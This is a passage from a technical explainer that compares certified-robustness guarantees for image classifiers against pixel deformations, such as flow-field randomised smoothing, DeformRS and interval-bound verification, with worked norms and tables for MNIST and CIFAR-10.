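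The paper reports certified accuracy of 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels, though its detailed results give 69.48% for the best CIFAR-10 setting. These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower ones for the flow-field certificates with δ = 0.5. The radius here limits ‖ψ‖₂, the square root of the summed squares of all the displacements (often called the energy of the field), whereas δ limits each displacement separately.

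| Flow field | ‖ψ‖₂ on MNIST | ‖ψ‖₂ on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel moves by 2 pixels | 2 | 2 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.06 pixels | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Every pixel moves by 2 pixels | 56 | 64 |

A two-pixel shift of the whole picture is therefore about 30 times too large for the certificate. The paper gives a smaller norm for this shift, about 40 on MNIST, but that is still far outside the certificate. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates for free flow fields cover only imperceptible deformations. With much stronger smoothing, they certified about 42% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 10, but that radius still allows an average movement of only about 0.3 pixels.

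Putting the noise on a few parameters instead gave guarantees against much larger movements. Random angles gave guarantees for 91.82% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 39% of ImageNet pictures against rotations of up to 10 degrees. Random shifts gave guarantees for 88.80% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 48.20% of ImageNet pictures against shifts of up to five pixels.

All these guarantees assume that the classifier applies the attacker's and defender's displacements to the original picture in one step. Additive smoothing doesn't need this assumption, because (x + δ) + n is the same as x + (δ + n). Resampling a picture twice, however, can give a different result from resampling it once with the combined displacement. If an attacker shifts the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 left by half a pixel and the defender then shifts it back, the result is 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1, because each step blurs the edge. A defender who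 receives an already deformed picture can't apply both displacements to the original. Alfarra and colleagues say that their guarantee is weaker in this respect, and that it is suited to defending against attackers who control the settings of a simulator or image generator.

### The guarantees side by side

| Certificate | What it covers | How it measures the budget | Certainty | Classifier it applies to |
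|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT with a verifier | Additive changes | Each pixel value separately | Deterministic | The network itself |
| LipNeXt | Additive changes | All pixel values together | Deterministic | The network itself, with a special design |
| Randomised smoothing | Additive changes | All pixel values together | Probabilistic | A vote over noisy copies |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Free flow fields | Each displacement separately, plus differences between neighbours | Deterministic | The network itself |
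| Super-DeepG | Rotation, scaling, shearing, translation | Angle, scale or shift | Deterministic | The network itself |
| DeformRS | Free flow fields, or deformations with a few parameters | All displacements or parameters together | Probabilistic | An average over deformed copies |

The guarantee is probabilistic because the defender estimates p by sampling. The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample overstates p for a given picture, not the chance that an attack succeeds, and the defender can reduce it by drawing more copies. If the estimate is sound, the certificate holds for every perturbation within the radius. But it applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original network without the random copies has no guarantee. Processing the copies also takes time. Standard smoothing with 10,000 of them took 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on one graphics card.

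Each of the two flow-field budgets allows deformations that the other excludes. With δ = 0.5 along each axis, every pixel of an MNIST digit may move at once, for a total energy of up to 20, ten times the DeformRS radius. DeformRS, however, allows a single pixel to move a distance of two pixels, which δ = 0.5 rules out.

Pixel bounds can also cover an attacker who deforms a picture and then adds noise. The verifier only has to extend each pixel's interval by ε in both directions. In the two-pixel example, noise could darken x₁ and brighten x₀, so the lower limit on the lead would fall from 0.0625 to 0.0625 − 2ε. The proof would still succeed for any ε below 0.031, or about 8/255. In a real picture, the noise would widen the intervals at hundreds or thousands of pixels, and many proofs that succeed for the deformation alone would fail.
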